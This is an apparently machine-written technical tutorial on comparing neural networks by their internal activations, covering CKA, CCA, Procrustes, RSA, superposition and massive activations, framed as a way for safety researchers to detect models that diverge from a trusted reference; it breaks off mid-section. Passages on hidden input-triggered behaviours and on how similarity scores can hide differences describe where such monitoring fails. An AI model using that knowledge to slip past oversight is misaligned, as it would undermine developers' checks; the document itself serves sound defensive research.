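# Comparing neural networks by their internal activations to detect divergent behaviour

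## What it means for two networks to work in the same way

Researchers compare the internal activations of neural networks to find out whether models that behave alike also compute their answers in the same way. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so two networks can reach the same answers by different means. A test that compares only answers will miss the difference. Researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning have therefore developed methods that examine activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer. AI safety researchers use these methods to look for models that have drifted from a version people trust.

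### Layers, activations and representations

A network computes in layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixels, and the last layer gives one score for each category.

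Large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a separate list of numbers for each token through the network's layers. Each layer computes a result from these lists and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Researchers often take activations from it because everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through it.

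Training starts from random weights, and a number called the random seed determines them. Two models are replicates if they share a design, a dataset and a training recipe but start from different seeds. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, for instance to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so the two are usually much more similar than two replicates are.

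A single activation gives little information, so comparing networks requires many inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. For example, taking one activation from each of 1,000 sentences at a layer with 768 neurons gives a matrix of 1,000 rows and 768 columns. If two models receive the same inputs, the rows of their matrices correspond, but the columns need not match in meaning or even in number.

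### Outputs, arrangement and exchange

Two networks can "work in the same way" in several senses. In the plainest sense, they are functionally similar if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are representationally similar if they arrange inputs alike internally, so that inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Researchers judge this from the activations alone. A third sense is that one network can use the other's internal state. Researchers check this with a causal transfer test, in which they put activations from one network into the other and measure the resulting behaviour.

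In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) add an algorithmic level and an implementation level of similarity. Two models are similar at the algorithmic level if they go through the same computational steps. For example, two transformers may both sort strings correctly but use different sorting algorithms. Models are similar at the implementation level if their individual components do the same specialised job. Similarity is a matter of degree at every level.

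Two classifiers can give the same outputs on every test image while relying on different features. Suppose every image in the training and test sets shows a red square, a blue circle or a green triangle. A classifier that uses only colour and one that uses only shape will both label every image correctly, but they will disagree on the other six combinations of these colours and shapes. Given a red circle, for example, the colour classifier gives the label for red squares, and the shape classifier gives the label for blue circles.

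In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of network on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where the cues conflicted. All three kinds relied mostly on colour, and for two of them, accuracy on every other cue fell to chance, which was one in three. To get a network that relied on one of the neglected cues, the researchers had to train it on the full range of combinations of cues, labelled by that cue.

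The outputs of the two classifiers do not show what each one represents internally. A classifier that answers by colour may have discarded shape in its first layers, or it may carry shape all the way through without using it. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that shape can remain encoded in intermediate layers even when texture, another surface cue, decides the answer. If the colour classifier has discarded shape, a layer would place a red circle right next to a red square. If it still carries shape, the layer could keep them well apart, much as the shape classifier does.

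*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measured the arrangement directly in an Inception network, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet photo collection. It compared each probe image with one image of matching shape and one of matching colour, and recorded which of the two lay nearer to the probe in the network's features. The shape match was nearer for 68% of probes in one image set and 97% in another. The networks of Scimeca and colleagues relied on colour instead, so one has to test each network to find out which cue it relies on.

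Another test is whether one network can use the other's activations. Suppose a small trained map carries the colour classifier's activations into the later layers of the shape classifier. On the original test images this can work perfectly, since the map only has to send "red" to wherever the shape classifier puts squares. On a red circle, the result depends on whether the colour classifier's activations retain any information about shape. If they do, the combined network may answer correctly by shape, using information that never affected the colour classifier's own answers. Such information lies in the behavioural null space, the directions in activation space along which a change does not alter the output. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) gives this as one reason why successfully joining two networks does not prove that they perform a task in the same way.

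Matching activations also do not guarantee matching behaviour. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) took seven fixed representations of small photographs, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a final classifier on top. Each photograph had a texture overlaid on it. They used the same representations in two training conditions. When the texture matched the object no more often than chance during training, the classifier named the right object in 57% of images where the two conflicted. When the texture always matched the object during training, the classifier named the right object in 11% of those images and gave the texture's category in 86%.

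As Klabunde and colleagues explain, a difference in outputs is stronger evidence about representations than agreement is. If two models differ clearly in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does in the experiment with fixed representations. If the outputs agree, the representations may be similar or different. The models may also disagree on other inputs if the test inputs were easy.

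### Why neurons do not line up

Comparing neuron 1 of one network with neuron 1 of another fails because the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons in a layer, and reordering the weights applied to their outputs to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Replicates start from different random weights, so nothing makes a given function likely to end up at the same position in both.

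Matching each neuron to its closest counterpart in another network helps only a little. *Convergent Learning* (2015) grouped neurons from two image networks with different starting weights and found many-to-many correspondence; in one group, four neurons from the first network and three from the second had learned similar features. Gurnee and colleagues took five replicates of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and correlated the neurons of one with those of the others over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each of the other models. The best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized version and about 4% in the small version.

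The cutoff is a matter of judgement. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 5.7% of neurons above it in the small model late in training, but 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. Switching off the shared neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off the rest had little effect. A comparison based only on the shared neurons would therefore include important ones but leave most of the network unmatched.

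Much of the apparent difference between two networks is only in how they spread the same information across their neurons. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks from different seeds on the same toy problem. The most active neurons of the two networks traced quite different curves over the dataset. But when the researchers combined each network's neurons into weighted sums, chosen to match as closely as possible, the curves were almost identical. In an image classifier, they also reduced a layer of 512 neurons to just 25 such combinations with almost no loss of accuracy. Two networks may therefore share directions that each combine many neurons, even when their individual neurons differ.

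### What a measure should ignore

A useful measure must therefore ignore some differences between representations and detect others. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation leaves the score unchanged. The mildest transformation is reordering the neurons. Rotation is broader and turns the whole cloud of activations about the origin, preserving every distance and angle between inputs. Reflections also preserve these, and together rotations and reflections are called orthogonal transformations. Uniform scaling multiplies every number by the same factor, so the ratios between distances stay the same. An invertible linear map is broader still and may stretch one direction, squeeze another and slant the axes, as long as another linear map can undo it.

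The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer's weights can undo them. If a representation X is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights W are replaced with A⁻¹W, the next layer computes (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW, so the output does not change. Raghu and colleagues favoured this broad invariance for that reason.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two objections to measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank, meaning that no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. With 500 inputs and a layer of 1,000 neurons, a trained network and an untrained one could receive identical scores. Second, such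 a measure ignores stretching, and so discards information about how much the activations vary in each direction. Replicates tend to agree on which directions vary most, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along those directions. They recommended ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for colour and one for shape, and places a red square at (0, 0), a red circle at (0, 1) and a blue square at (2, 0). The red square's nearest neighbour is the red circle, at distance 1. If we multiply the shape axis by four, the red circle moves to distance 4, and the blue square, still at distance 2, becomes the nearest neighbour. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map treats the original and stretched layers as the same, while one that ignores only rotation and uniform scaling registers a change from grouping by colour to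 grouping by shape. Neither result is wrong. The next layer could undo the stretch, but we can't tell whether it does in a particular network from this layer's activations alone.

### How the methods developed

Comparing the relations among items, rather than the items' own codes, is older than modern neural networks. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) trace the practice through cognitive science to work by Shepard and Chipman in 1970, and complain that the fields involved have often duplicated one another's efforts. Its best-known form comes from neuroscience. Brain scans record from small blocks of tissue, while computer models have artificial units, and no one could say which unit corresponded to which block. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a method, known as RSA, that doesn't require matching them.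 Researchers tabulate how dissimilar each pair of stimuli is for the brain and for the model, then compare the two tables.

In machine learning, Lenc and Vedaldi investigated whether the differences between networks retrained on the same data were genuine or only apparent in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014; conference version 2015). They used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and checked whether the hybrid (a "Franken-CNN") still classified images well.

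Measures based on canonical correlation followed in 2017 with SVCCA. Canonical correlation is a statistical technique that finds the best-matching weighted sums in two sets of variables. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare layers during training with their final state, and found that the layers nearest the input settled first. Two years later Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two representations relate the same inputs to one another. CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks with different seeds and widths where the earlier measures failed.

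All of these scores are correlational, and none of them measures whether a network uses the patterns the score detects. A more recent line of work, which includes Grant (2025), compares models by intervening on them. Grant's method learns a rotation for each of two models, swaps the matching part of an activation between them in both directions (an interchange intervention), and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. One of the test cases was a pair of small language models, one fine-tuned to be toxic and the other not.

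### Divergence from what?

Comparing mechanisms is useful for safety because developers can test a model on only a small part of what it will meet. If its mechanism differs from that of a model they trust, the two may behave differently on untested inputs, as the colour and shape classifiers do on a red circle. The mechanism can also change quickly. In another experiment by Park and colleagues, networks first trained on images with an unreliable texture cue named the right object in about 30% of conflicting images. After a single pass through further training data in which texture always predicted the label, they did so in under 5%.

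A network is divergent only relative to some standard. The standard can be another network, called the reference model, such as a base model, an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), or a model with a good record. It can also be a written procedure, such as "count the items, then print one mark for each". The colour and shape classifiers diverge equally from each other, and only the purpose of the system makes one of them wrong.

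Many internal differences between networks are harmless. Retraining a network from a new random seed leaves most individual neurons without a close counterpart in the original, but nobody considers the retrained network dangerous for that reason. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so some internal change is a sign that it worked.

Agreement between networks can also mislead, because they may share a fault. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. The networks relied most on ethnicity, and the ranking of the cues stayed the same across ten random starts. Comparing two of those networks could therefore reveal nothing unusual. A researcher would need a reference without that fault to expose it.

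## Choosing the reference, the inputs and the activations to compare

Before computing any score, a researcher has to choose a reference, a set of inputs and the activations to compare. Each choice can produce a difference unrelated to behaviour, or hide one that reflects divergent behaviour.

### The reference

A replicate shows how much two models differ when only the random seed has changed, which makes it a useful baseline for judging other differences. It can't reveal a fault that comes from the training data or recipe, as with the face classifiers that relied most on ethnicity.

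Using a base model or an earlier checkpoint as the reference shows what later training changed, which helps a developer check whether fine-tuning did more than intended. It can't reveal a fault the reference already had. If a base model learned a prejudice from its web text and fine-tuning didn't change it, the prejudice won't show up as a difference between the two models.

A reference model from another family can expose a fault that related models share. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found an internal feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they found a party-alignment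 feature in the DeepSeek model too. If they had compared the two Qwen-based models with each other, they might have classed the feature as one the models had in common. However, an unrelated reference also differs from the tested model in many ways that are mostly harmless.

If researchers already know which models in a set behave well and which behave badly, they can ask which group a new model resembles. The two groups have to match in other respects. If all the bad models were trained with one method and all the good ones with another, a new model could resemble the bad group only because it was trained the same way. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 image models and found that training objective, such as classifying images or matching them to captions, separated them more clearly than architecture or size did.

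A written procedure has no activations, so the researcher has to work out what it implies about a network's activations. For example, if a network follows the procedure "count the items, then print one mark for each", some part of its activations should depend on the number of items and not on what they are. In that part, the activations for five apples should be closer to those for five chairs than to those for six apples. A written procedure can expose a fault that every available model shares, but it covers only the steps that someone thought to write down.

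### The inputs

Both models must receive the same inputs, and the choice of inputs can decide whether a difference appears. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared Google's Gemma-2-9B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. The two models matched closely at every depth on ordinary web text, but much less closely in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. A researcher who used only web text could have concluded that fine-tuning had changed very little inside the model.

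Text chosen to trigger a particular behaviour gives the best chance of finding a difference, but only if someone already suspects that behaviour. Ordinary text requires no such guess, but may contain few examples of the behaviour. If 20 of 2,000 inputs trigger a hidden behaviour, and the two models no longer share any neighbours on those 20, the average score falls by only about 1%. It is better to score the triggering inputs separately, next to a control set of similar wording and length without the trigger. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who were looking for differences nobody had suspected, used equal parts of web text and chat conversations.

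Scores also depend on how the inputs differ from one another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) compared 16 language models using RSA. The average score was 0.48 across a varied set of sentences, 0.52 across differently worded prompts for the same task, and 0.33 across sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. In a separate experiment, lists of made-up words still scored 0.31, so models' representations can be similar to a fair degree even for meaningless text.

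Wolfram and Schein tested models on strings of random characters. The early and late layers of different models agreed on which strings were neighbours because they grouped the strings by their last few characters. A high similarity score on unusual inputs may therefore reflect only this kind of surface grouping.

Researchers must also decide whether to use fixed text or text the models generate. Fixed text keeps the rows matched, but the behaviour of concern may arise only when a model generates its own text. If each model writes its own answer, the answers soon differ, and the activations will differ simply because the words do. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* by using only fixed prompts. A compromise is to record an answer from each model and then run both models over both answers.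 The rows match again, and the activations cover text that one of the models produced. The other model might never have produced that text, so it makes sense to report results for the two sets of answers separately.

### The layer

Klabunde and colleagues made an early attempt to compare large language models, using 11 models with about 7 billion parameters (weights) each. For a second dataset, they added two models specialised in code. They compared only the last layer's activations at the final token of each prompt, reasoning that models with similar activations there should also give similar outputs.

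Four measures with the same invariances often disagreed about which models were alike. The average rank correlation between the measures was 0.35 on common-sense questions and 0.65 on programming tasks. Between the two datasets, the average was only 0.34. Falcon, for example, looked unusual on the common-sense questions under two of the measures but not the other two. These models are now old, and the last layer reveals little about how a model arrives at its answer. But the study is a good reason not to rely on one measure and one dataset.

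Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, took the last token's activation at the end of each layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbours. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score for every pair of layers in every pair of models. A text's neighbours tended to change with depth within a model but to be similar at similar relative depths in different models. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

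For one text about climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Neighbours chosen at random would overlap by about 0.5%. Llama's layer 30 shared no neighbours with Llama's layer 10, but six with Gemma's layer 40.

Comparing layer 20 of one model with layer 20 of another can therefore give a false alarm if the models have different numbers of layers. Relative depth is a better but still rough guide. In the climbing example, Llama's layer 10 is 31% of the way through the model, and Gemma's layer 20 is 48%. When the researchers compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, and many middle layers of the large model corresponded to a few in the small one. Scoring all pairs of layers is safer. A model and its fine-tuned version usually have the same layers, so matching them by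 number is a reasonable start.

### The tokens

The researcher has to turn each text's token activations into rows. One option is to keep only the last token's activation. In most current language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. However, this may give the ending too much weight. Many of the texts near the climbing text in Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

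Another option is mean pooling, which averages the activations of all tokens in a text. Wu and Khosla did this, leaving out padding and special markers. Averaging gives the end of the text less weight, but it also dilutes brief differences between the models. If they differ at only one token out of 200, averaging divides that difference by 200.

Keeping a separate row for every token avoids the dilution but requires the tokens to match. Models from different families often use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokeniser might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbel" and "ievable", so the token "believ" has no exact counterpart in the second split.

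Jiralerspong and Bricken matched such tokens by growing a window of text in each model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the method to four models at once. In the example, the windows start with "un" and "unbel". The method lengthens the shorter window at each step, so they become "unbeliev" and "unbel", then "unbeliev" and "unbelievable", then "unbelievable" in both. Ognev and colleagues then take the activation at the last token of each window, because the text up to that point is the same in both models. *CSD* (2026), a method for training one model on another's predictions, matches tokens in a similar way but uses character positions in the original text, so it doesn't have to turn tokens back into text. Last-token matching leaves out the earlier tokens in each window, so the comparison misses any differences between the models at those tokens.

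### Very large values

Even when the rows match, a few very large numbers can determine the score. In many language models, a few tokens have values in a few fixed dimensions that are far larger than all the others. These values, called massive activations, occur most reliably at the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed each token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. In every model, over 98% of the tokens produced a massive activation there, but they rarely did so in later positions.

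The first token's activation becomes very large because of the attention step, which normally brings in information from earlier tokens. The first token has none, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This pushes its activation towards a direction that an early layer greatly amplifies. Layers near the end cancel the large values, so these values mainly affect comparisons of middle layers. The first token also tends to be an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that after the layer where the large values arise, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input.

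When the first token's activation is much larger than the others and points in a fixed direction, mean pooling makes unrelated texts look alike. Suppose each text has ten tokens, the first with an activation of length 1,000 in that fixed direction and the other nine with activations of length 10. Those nine add up to a length of at most 90, so the average points almost entirely in the first token's direction. Any two such texts will have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when averaging over all tokens gave a similarity of about 1.000 for practically any two words.

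The usual remedy is to leave out the first token, but this may not be enough. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at full stops and line breaks. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, and found attention sinks at punctuation and at words such as "the" and "of". The size of every token's activation is therefore worth checking in both models.

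The size of massive activations also depends on the model's design. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed in where they normalise (rescale) their activations. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. Two models can therefore differ greatly in their massive activations for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

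A few dimensions can also dominate similarity scores across ordinary tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tested for this by removing the one, three or five dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity, then measuring how well the similarities before and after removal agreed. If removing five dimensions out of thousands changes the pattern of similarities, those five largely determined the score. Cárdenas Piepereit suspects a similar cause in a test where CKA rated two untrained networks as far more alike than their trained versions, even with the first token excluded. The mutual nearest-neighbour score instead rated the trained versions as more alike. That test covered one pair of models and a few dozen concepts.

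Fine-tuning may not change which dimensions have the largest activations. According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), Llama 2 7B has massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and so does LLaVA-1.5-7B, a descendant fine-tuned to handle images. If the base model is the reference, these shared dimensions can make the two models look more alike than they are in their other dimensions.

Besides removing the dominant dimensions, researchers can rescale every dimension to the same spread or use a score based on neighbour ranks. Rescaling gives a dimension that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot, so it can amplify noise. Sun and colleagues found that the large values in the dominant dimensions act much like extra fixed weights in the model, so a change in them after fine-tuning is worth reporting. It is best to give the score both with and without these dimensions.

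### Features that share neurons

Superposition is harder to correct for. A network is in superposition if it represents more features than it has neurons. The directions for the features then can't all be at right angles to each other, so some unrelated features overlap. Two networks can represent the same features but differ in which ones overlap, so two inputs may have similar activations in one network and dissimilar activations in the other.

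Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how much this lowers the scores. Let z be the list of n features of an input, and suppose a network stores them in m neurons as y = Az, with m smaller than n. The similarity of inputs i and j is then

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA

The matrix G records how much each pair of features overlaps. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then with many inputs both RSA (computed from these similarities) and the linear form of CKA approach

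tr(GₐG_b) / √(tr(Gₐ²) tr(G_b²))

for networks a and b, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features themselves no longer appear in the formula, only their overlaps. If both networks arrange the same features independently at random, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, that is about 0.09, even though the networks represent exactly the same features. The features also remain recoverable if few enough are active at once.

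In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks sharing only some of their features could score as more similar than two networks with identical features, if the second pair compressed its features more. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something new. Random arrangements of features are a worst case, however. A fine-tuned model probably arranges most features as its base model does, so superposition should distort their score less than it would for replicates or unrelated models.

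Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, showed that changing the random seed is enough to change how a network arranges features across its neurons. They trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for the features both networks in a pair had learned, almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

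The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then compare these features instead of the neurons. When Longon and colleagues did this, the score rose clearly in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell in those with 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron pairs had learned few features in common. In image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the scores rose in deep layers.

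Liu and colleagues also found higher scores with sparse autoencoders for most of the pretrained image models and layers they tested. But they trained the autoencoders so that one model's features could also reconstruct the other model's activations, which by itself favours a high score. Ognev and colleagues, who trained one dictionary for four language models, acknowledge that part of the agreement they measured may come from the training objective. A method that rewards shared features may also miss the differences that safety researchers are looking for. It is therefore best to report the score for the original activations as well.

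### What to record

Anyone who wants to repeat or judge a comparison needs to know:

- the exact version and numerical precision of each model, and how the reference is related to the model under test
- the source and number of the inputs, with any triggering text and its control set listed separately
- the prompt format, and whether the text was fixed or came from one of the models
- the layers compared, the rule for pairing them, and the point within each layer where the activations come from
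- the token position or pooling method, and which tokens it leaves out
- the method for matching tokenisers, and the share of tokens it discards
- the tokens and dimensions with the largest values in each model, and the score with and without them
- any rescaling or sparse autoencoder, including what the autoencoder was trained on, how well it reconstructs each model's activations, and the score without it

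## Computing similarity scores from activations

Once the rows of two representations match, a similarity measure reduces the pair to a single number. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two families. Measures in the first family fit a map from one model's neurons to the other's and score the fit. Those in the second build a table for each model of how similar the inputs are to one another, then compare the two tables.

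Let X and Y be the two representations, with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each neuron. Nearly every measure starts by centring them, subtracting each column's average so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. This removes any part of the activation that is the same for every input, including a massive activation that never varies. The measures then use two kinds of product. XᵀY has one entry for each pair of neurons, and XXᵀ has one entry for each pair of inputs, which is large if the two inputs have similar activations in X. The Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries and measures the matrix's overall size.

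A small example makes it possible to work out each score by hand. Model X has one neuron for colour and one for shape, and it places four inputs at the corners of a square: a red circle at (1, 1), a red triangle at (1, −1), a blue circle at (−1, 1) and a blue triangle at (−1, −1). Model Y is the same but stretches the colour axis threefold, so its red circle is at (3, 1). The columns already average zero, and the products are

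XᵀX = diag(4, 4), YᵀY = diag(36, 4), XᵀY = diag(12, 4)

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all other entries are zero.

### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower model has no directions left. The usual score is the average of these correlations, ρ₁ to ρ_p, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower model. Kornblith and colleagues give a way to compute them without any search:

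1. Centre X and Y.
2. Replace each with an orthonormal basis, Q_X or Q_Y. This is a set of perpendicular columns of length 1 from which one can rebuild all the original columns.
3. Find the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Any matrix acts as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Here they equal the canonical correlations.
4. Average them.

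Step 2 discards the lengths of the axes and the angles between them, so applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the CCA score. In the square example, dividing each column by its length gives the same basis for both models, so both correlations and the score are 1 despite the threefold stretch.

CCA takes little compute for layers with a few thousand neurons, but like any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps, it needs more inputs than neurons. A layer with 4,096 neurons needs far more than 4,096 inputs. CCA also counts every direction equally, so directions that are mostly noise affect the average as much as the main ones.

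SVCCA is one of two variants of CCA that reduce the influence of noise. It first finds each representation's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. It keeps enough of them to account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to the components it kept. Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the score. Other linear maps leave the score unchanged only if they don't change which directions SVCCA keeps.

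PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's neurons, scaled to length 1, xⱼ is the column for neuron j, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. A direction counts for more if it accounts for more of X. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the models can change the score, and so can rotating X. Published versions of PWCCA also differ, so two papers can report different scores for the same activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the original code, which sets αᵢ to the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs. In the square example every correlation is 1, so SVCCA and PWCCA both give 1.

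### Predicting one model from the other

Linear regression fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of Y's neurons. The score is the share of X's variance that the fit explains:

R²(X from Y) = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖_F² / ‖X‖_F² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖_F² / ‖X‖_F²

This score is asymmetric because one model may contain information that the other lacks. Suppose one model encodes colour and shape in directions of equal size, and another encodes only colour. The two-feature model predicts the colour-only model perfectly, since the regression can give shape a weight of zero, so R² is 1. When the colour-only model is used to predict the two-feature model, R² is 0.5 because it has no information about shape. If the shape direction were three times as large as the colour direction, this R² would fall to 0.1.

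Reporting R² in both directions can help a developer interpret a change. If a base model's activations predict those of its fine-tuned version poorly, but the fine-tuned version's activations predict the base model's well, fine-tuning has probably added information and removed little. In the square example, R² is 1 in both directions because a linear map can undo a stretch.

With many neurons, a regression can fit its own data almost perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore fit the regression on some inputs and score it on others. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) averages the score over five such splits.

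### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It measures how far apart the two clouds of activations remain after the best possible alignment:

min_Q ‖Y − XQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The last term contains the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, so no one has to search for the best rotation Q. The steps are to centre both matrices, divide each by its Frobenius norm, and add up the singular values of XᵀY. The sum is a similarity from 0 to 1:

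s = ‖XᵀY‖_* / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F)

The squared distance is then 2 − 2s. Dividing by the norms makes the measure invariant to uniform scaling as well as rotation. The formula also works if the models have different numbers of neurons. Most of the computation goes into finding the singular values of a matrix with one row for each neuron of X and one column for each neuron of Y.

In the square example, the singular values of XᵀY are 12 and 4, which add up to 16. The Frobenius norms are √8 and √40, so s = 16/√320, or about 0.89. The score is below 1 because Procrustes, unlike CCA, is sensitive to the stretch.

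Papers convert this quantity into a Procrustes score in different ways, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the squared distance, which is 0.21 here. Gröger and colleagues divide the distance between the centred matrices by the norm of one of them and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.37 if the divisor is the stretched model's norm.

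Soft matching is stricter than Procrustes. It pairs individual neurons, and can split a neuron among several counterparts if the models differ in width. Its score stays the same when neurons are reordered but can change when the activations are rotated, so it suits questions about single neurons.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment in its linear form compares the same matrices through squares:

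CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Rotating or uniformly scaling the activations does not change CKA. In the square example, the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. The two norms in the denominator are √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 and √(36² + 4²) = 36.2, so CKA is about 0.78.

Kornblith and colleagues show that ‖XᵀY‖_F² equals the sum of the entrywise products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA therefore belongs to the family of measures that compare tables of inputs, even though it can also be computed from neurons. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 neurons, a table of token pairs takes about 40 gigabytes of memory in single precision, while a table of neuron pairs takes about 67 megabytes. Neither calculation requires singular values, so CKA takes less computation than CCA or Procrustes.

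Rewriting CKA in terms of principal components shows what it emphasises:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Here uᵢ contains the values of X's i-th component across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is proportional to that component's variance; vⱼ and μⱼ are defined the same way for Y. CKA weights each match between two components in proportion to the product of their variances. Setting every λ and μ to 1 gives the sum used in the version of CCA that averages squared correlations. Procrustes falls between CKA and CCA in how heavily it weights high-variance components, because it adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares.

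A kernel version of CKA replaces the dot products with another similarity function. The common RBF kernel falls towards zero as two inputs move apart, so it gives nearby pairs more influence. Kornblith and colleagues found that this kernel gave similar results to linear CKA in most of their experiments. The plain CKA formula gives unrelated representations a score above zero, but a debiased version corrects this.

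### RSA and its relation to CKA

Representational similarity analysis starts from distances:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of inputs in model X, which gives a table D_X. Do the same for model Y.
2. Keep each pair once. With 1,000 inputs, that leaves 499,500 distances per model.
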